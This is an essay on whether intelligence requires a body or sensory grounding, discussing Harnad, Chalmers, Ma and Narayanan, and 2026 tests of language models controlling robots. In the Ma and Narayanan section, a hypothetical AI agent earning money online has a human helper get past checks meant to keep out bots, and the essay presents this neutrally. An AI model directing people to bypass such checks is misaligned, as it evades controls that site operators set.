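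A much smaller 2017 study found that children with the most severe form made more mistakes than healthy children when matching pairs of pictures using eye movements. The cause of this difference is hard to identify because that form also causes serious breathing problems and can restrict schooling. Together, the studies make it unlikely that children need to crawl and walk to develop normal intelligence. They can't show what would happen to a child who had never moved or sensed anything, because all these children could see, hear, feel and move their eyes.

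### Turning the pieces in Tetris

Movement can make reasoning easier, even if people can reason without it. In the video game Tetris, pieces of different shapes fall from the top of the screen, and the player presses a button to turn each one so that it fits with those below. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994), David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often turn a piece before deciding where to put it, because seeing it in another position helps them decide.

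A Tetris player can turn a piece by 90 degrees on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including about 200 to choose the button, while picturing the same turn takes roughly 1,000. Pressing the button therefore saves about 700 milliseconds, which matters when the piece is already falling. Kirsh and Maglio call such a movement an epistemic action, meaning one that a person performs to find something out or to make thinking easier, rather than to get directly closer to the goal. Gesturing while explaining a problem can help in much the same way.

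The body plays an enabling role here, and how much it helps depends on how long the thinker would take to work out the answer without acting. A program that can calculate all four positions of a piece in a millionth of a second gains nothing by rotating it on the screen. But an AI agent that runs code to see what happens, instead of predicting the result, is doing without hands something similar to what a player does by rotating a piece to see whether it fits.

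### The symbol grounding problem

Even if a mind can do without walking or sight, it may still need some connection to the things it thinks about. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines trying to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each unfamiliar symbol would lead to more unfamiliar symbols. This might just be possible, since people have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on a language they already knew and their experience of the world. But Harnad thinks that someone learning Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary would never get from the symbols to their meanings.

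Harnad argues that a computer that handles symbols only by their shape is like a book, whose words have meaning only for its readers. He asks how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them.

His solution starts with the senses. When someone sees a horse, the mind forms a copy of the shape the horse casts on the eye. From many such copies, it learns which features distinguish horses from other things, such as donkeys, and attaches a name to the category. Once some words have a basis in the senses, people can learn others through language. A person who has learned to recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", and may then recognise a zebra at first sight.

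If descriptions can ground new words in old ones, as in the zebra example, a fairly small set of words linked directly to the senses could support a large vocabulary. Blind people's knowledge of animals suggests that this set need not include words learned by sight.

Language models do not exactly fit the problem Harnad described, which concerned systems that combine symbols according to explicit rules. He said that neural networks were not symbol systems in this sense, and proposed using one to connect words with sensory input. But the networks in text-only models learn from words alone, so they lack that connection. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) is surprised by how much ChatGPT can do, but denies that it understands. He regards the grounding that words get from other words as parasitic on the direct grounding that comes from perceiving things and acting on them.

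### What a connection to the world consists of

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of grounding: perceiving and acting on things, receiving reliable information about them, and taking part in a community where people give and ask for reasons. A text-only model lacks the first. But it receives information about the world, because people's observations affect what they write, and the model is trained on what they write. The paper argues that any grounding language models have comes from people, so the models avoid the grounding problem without solving it.

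A language model depends on people with bodies for its text, and people depend on others in a similar way. Most people know about Antarctica only from those who have been there, and can still think about it. Unlike a language model, though, they have felt cold and seen ice, so they can relate what they read to something they have sensed.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish this link to the senses from reference, the relation between a representation and what it is about. They argue that Harnad's sensory solution fails. One reason to agree is that linking the word "horse" to an inner picture of a horse connects two things inside the system without explaining what makes either of them about horses. Harnad himself says that such a picture no more means a horse than a camera's image does. Xie and Alanwar report that Coelho Mollo and Millière think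 language models can refer to things without a body.

Even if reference doesn't require senses, they may still affect how fully someone grasps a concept. Xie and Alanwar compare a language's words to an index, which is useful only for what the user can look up. A text-only model can use the word "scarlet" correctly in a thousand sentences, but it has nothing like the sight of scarlet to look up. The model is missing one kind of knowledge, which is different from lacking the ability to reason.

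### A mind without any senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, asks whether something could think without ever having been able to sense anything. He calls such a being a pure thinker. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a floating man whom God creates fully formed in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would know that he existed without having perceived the world or his own body. Chalmers points out that the floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

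Chalmers asks us to imagine an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. If this is possible, thinking doesn't require senses, at least for arithmetic. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A pure thinker is conceivable, meaning that the description contains no apparent contradiction.
2. What is conceivable is possible, unless there is some particular reason to think otherwise.
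3. No such reason is convincing in this case.
4. Therefore a pure thinker is possible.

The argument depends most on its third step. Thinking might require senses or a body if all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. This is plausible for the concept of red, but much less so for the concept of two. Another possible reason is that all thinking involves the body or the surroundings. Chalmers accepts that some thinking does, but thinks the evidence that all thinking does is weak. Thinking might also turn out to have a hidden nature tied to the senses, as water turned out to have a hidden chemical nature. Chalmers replies that if an AI system did everything else that thinking involves, what it did would be on a par with thinking, whatever we called it. He admits that his case is far from conclusive.

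A pure thinker would still have limits. Chalmers expects it to be able to do mathematics and logic and to form abstract hypotheses about the world, such as the hypothesis that certain unknown quantities obey a certain law. But it could not fully grasp what "red" or "loud" means, or know how to ride a bicycle. It also could not think about Barack Obama in the usual way, because nothing would connect its thoughts to him.

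Language would let a being with no other senses read about Obama and then think about him, because the name reached it through a chain of people that began with Obama himself. The being would still have only a partial grasp of red. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thinking in language models, not that they actually think. He adds that text might count as a sense, since it comes from the outside world.

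None of this shows how a pure thinker could come to exist. Chalmers knows of no one who has lacked every sense since birth, and thinks such a person would very probably never develop the ability to think. So people may well need at least one sense to develop that ability. A machine might instead get its abilities from its builders or from training on text, in which case senses would be helpful but replaceable.

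If senses were essential to reasoning, adding them to a language model should make a large difference. Chalmers reports that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well as the version with images on written tests such as law exams. Researchers also found that models trained only on text arrange colours much as models whose training included pictures do. However, sight is of little use in written exams, so GPT-4's scores can't show that it adds nothing to other tasks. People often use mental images to solve problems, including mathematical ones.

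### Grounding without embodiment

Ma and Narayanan defend a middle position, that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. By grounding they mean that symbols get consistent meanings from things outside the symbols, and by embodiment they mean presence in the physical world. They take five well-known definitions of intelligence, including those of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet, and argue that anything with four properties would satisfy them all:

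| Property | Why a body is unnecessary, on their account | Needs grounding? |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | A digital agent can have goals and measure its progress | Yes |
| Prediction | Language models predict text very accurately | No |
| Understanding causes | An agent can act in a digital environment and observe the results | Yes |
| Learning from experience | Programs have mastered chess and Go by trial and error | Yes |

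They imagine, for example, a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money on the internet. It could sell software, compare its methods and drop the ones that earn least. A human helper moves the money and gets past checks meant to keep out bots, but only on the agent's instructions. The agent could be said to borrow the helper's body, but Hawking also relied on other people's hands, and people still credit him, not his helpers, with his physics.

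Ma and Narayanan's argument that intelligence doesn't need a body is valid. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and something without a body can have all four, then intelligence doesn't require a body. Their argument that intelligence needs grounding is not valid as it stands, because they treat properties that are enough for intelligence as also required. A boat is enough for crossing a river, and a boat has to float, but people can also cross on a bridge that doesn't float. Ma and Narayanan add that prediction alone can't meet any of the five definitions, but there might be other ways to meet them without grounding.

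Motivation is the weakest of the four properties in their case for grounding. They argue that a system that only handles symbols can't treat one state as better than another, so its values have to come from outside the symbols. But a program searching for a proof has a goal made entirely of symbols. It has to reach a certain line by steps that follow certain rules, and it can check whether it has done so even if the symbols don't refer to anything.

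They might answer that the rules of logic are an outside environment, as the rules of chess seem to be in their example. But then any game with a score would ground the symbols used in it, and that is a far weaker requirement than Harnad's. The same problem affects their claim that learning from experience needs grounding, because it relies on the same argument.

That leaves the understanding of causes, which they say requires an agent to act and see what happens. Acting is useful. Someone who only watches a barometer might think its falling needle causes storms, and could find out otherwise by moving the needle by hand. But people also learn about causes they can't affect, such as the Moon's pull on the tides. Ma and Narayanan themselves cite AI systems that learned about gravity from images alone. A learner can also read about other people's experiments, as students do in most science lessons.

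Ma and Narayanan also answer the objection that digital signals are too poor to convey the real world. A continuous signal can be reconstructed exactly from separate measurements taken at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. People hear sounds up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so roughly 40,000 measurements per second are enough, and compact discs use 44,100. A digital channel can therefore carry everything the ear detects. That doesn't mean written text can, and Ma and Narayanan suggest adding other modalities to make up for what text leaves out.

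They concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn some physical skills. That is still plausible, since a robot that drops a wet glass gets information about how to hold one that very few people have written down. They also expected intelligent machines to arise first with bodies, which now looks doubtful because the systems that reason best learned mainly from data and digital tasks.

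### Language models in control of robots

Researchers have used language models to direct robots since at least 2022, when Google's SayCan used one to help choose a robot's next action from a set of ready-made skills. Such systems test how far abilities learned largely without a body carry over to controlling one. In *Can Language Models Drive a Humanoid Robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. If the episodes were independent, that result is consistent with a true success rate of about 51% to 71%.

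Models built for robots can do better at a particular job. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier figure, which came from ten different tasks in a simulation, because it comes from a proof of concept with real parts and a single kind of work. A 96% success rate also means about one failure in every 25 attempts, which could be too many for a factory that packs thousands of parts a day.

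The results are evidence against the idea that a machine must start out with a body to be able to use one. They also cast some doubt on Spiegel's 2025 prediction that joining modalities together would not produce human-level movement and planning in the near term, although a model that fails in 39 of 100 episodes has probably not reached that level. A comparison with people would have to use the same controls, since someone steering a humanoid by typing commands might also make it fall at first.

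Connecting GPT-6.2 Astra to the humanoid seems to have given it a new way to use the abilities it already had, rather than more general intelligence. If having a body were part of general intelligence, the model would have gained part of it when the testers connected the robot and lost that part when they disconnected it, even though nothing it had learned had changed. Training it with a robot for a year would be different, because it might learn things about weight, friction and balance that it could still use without the robot.
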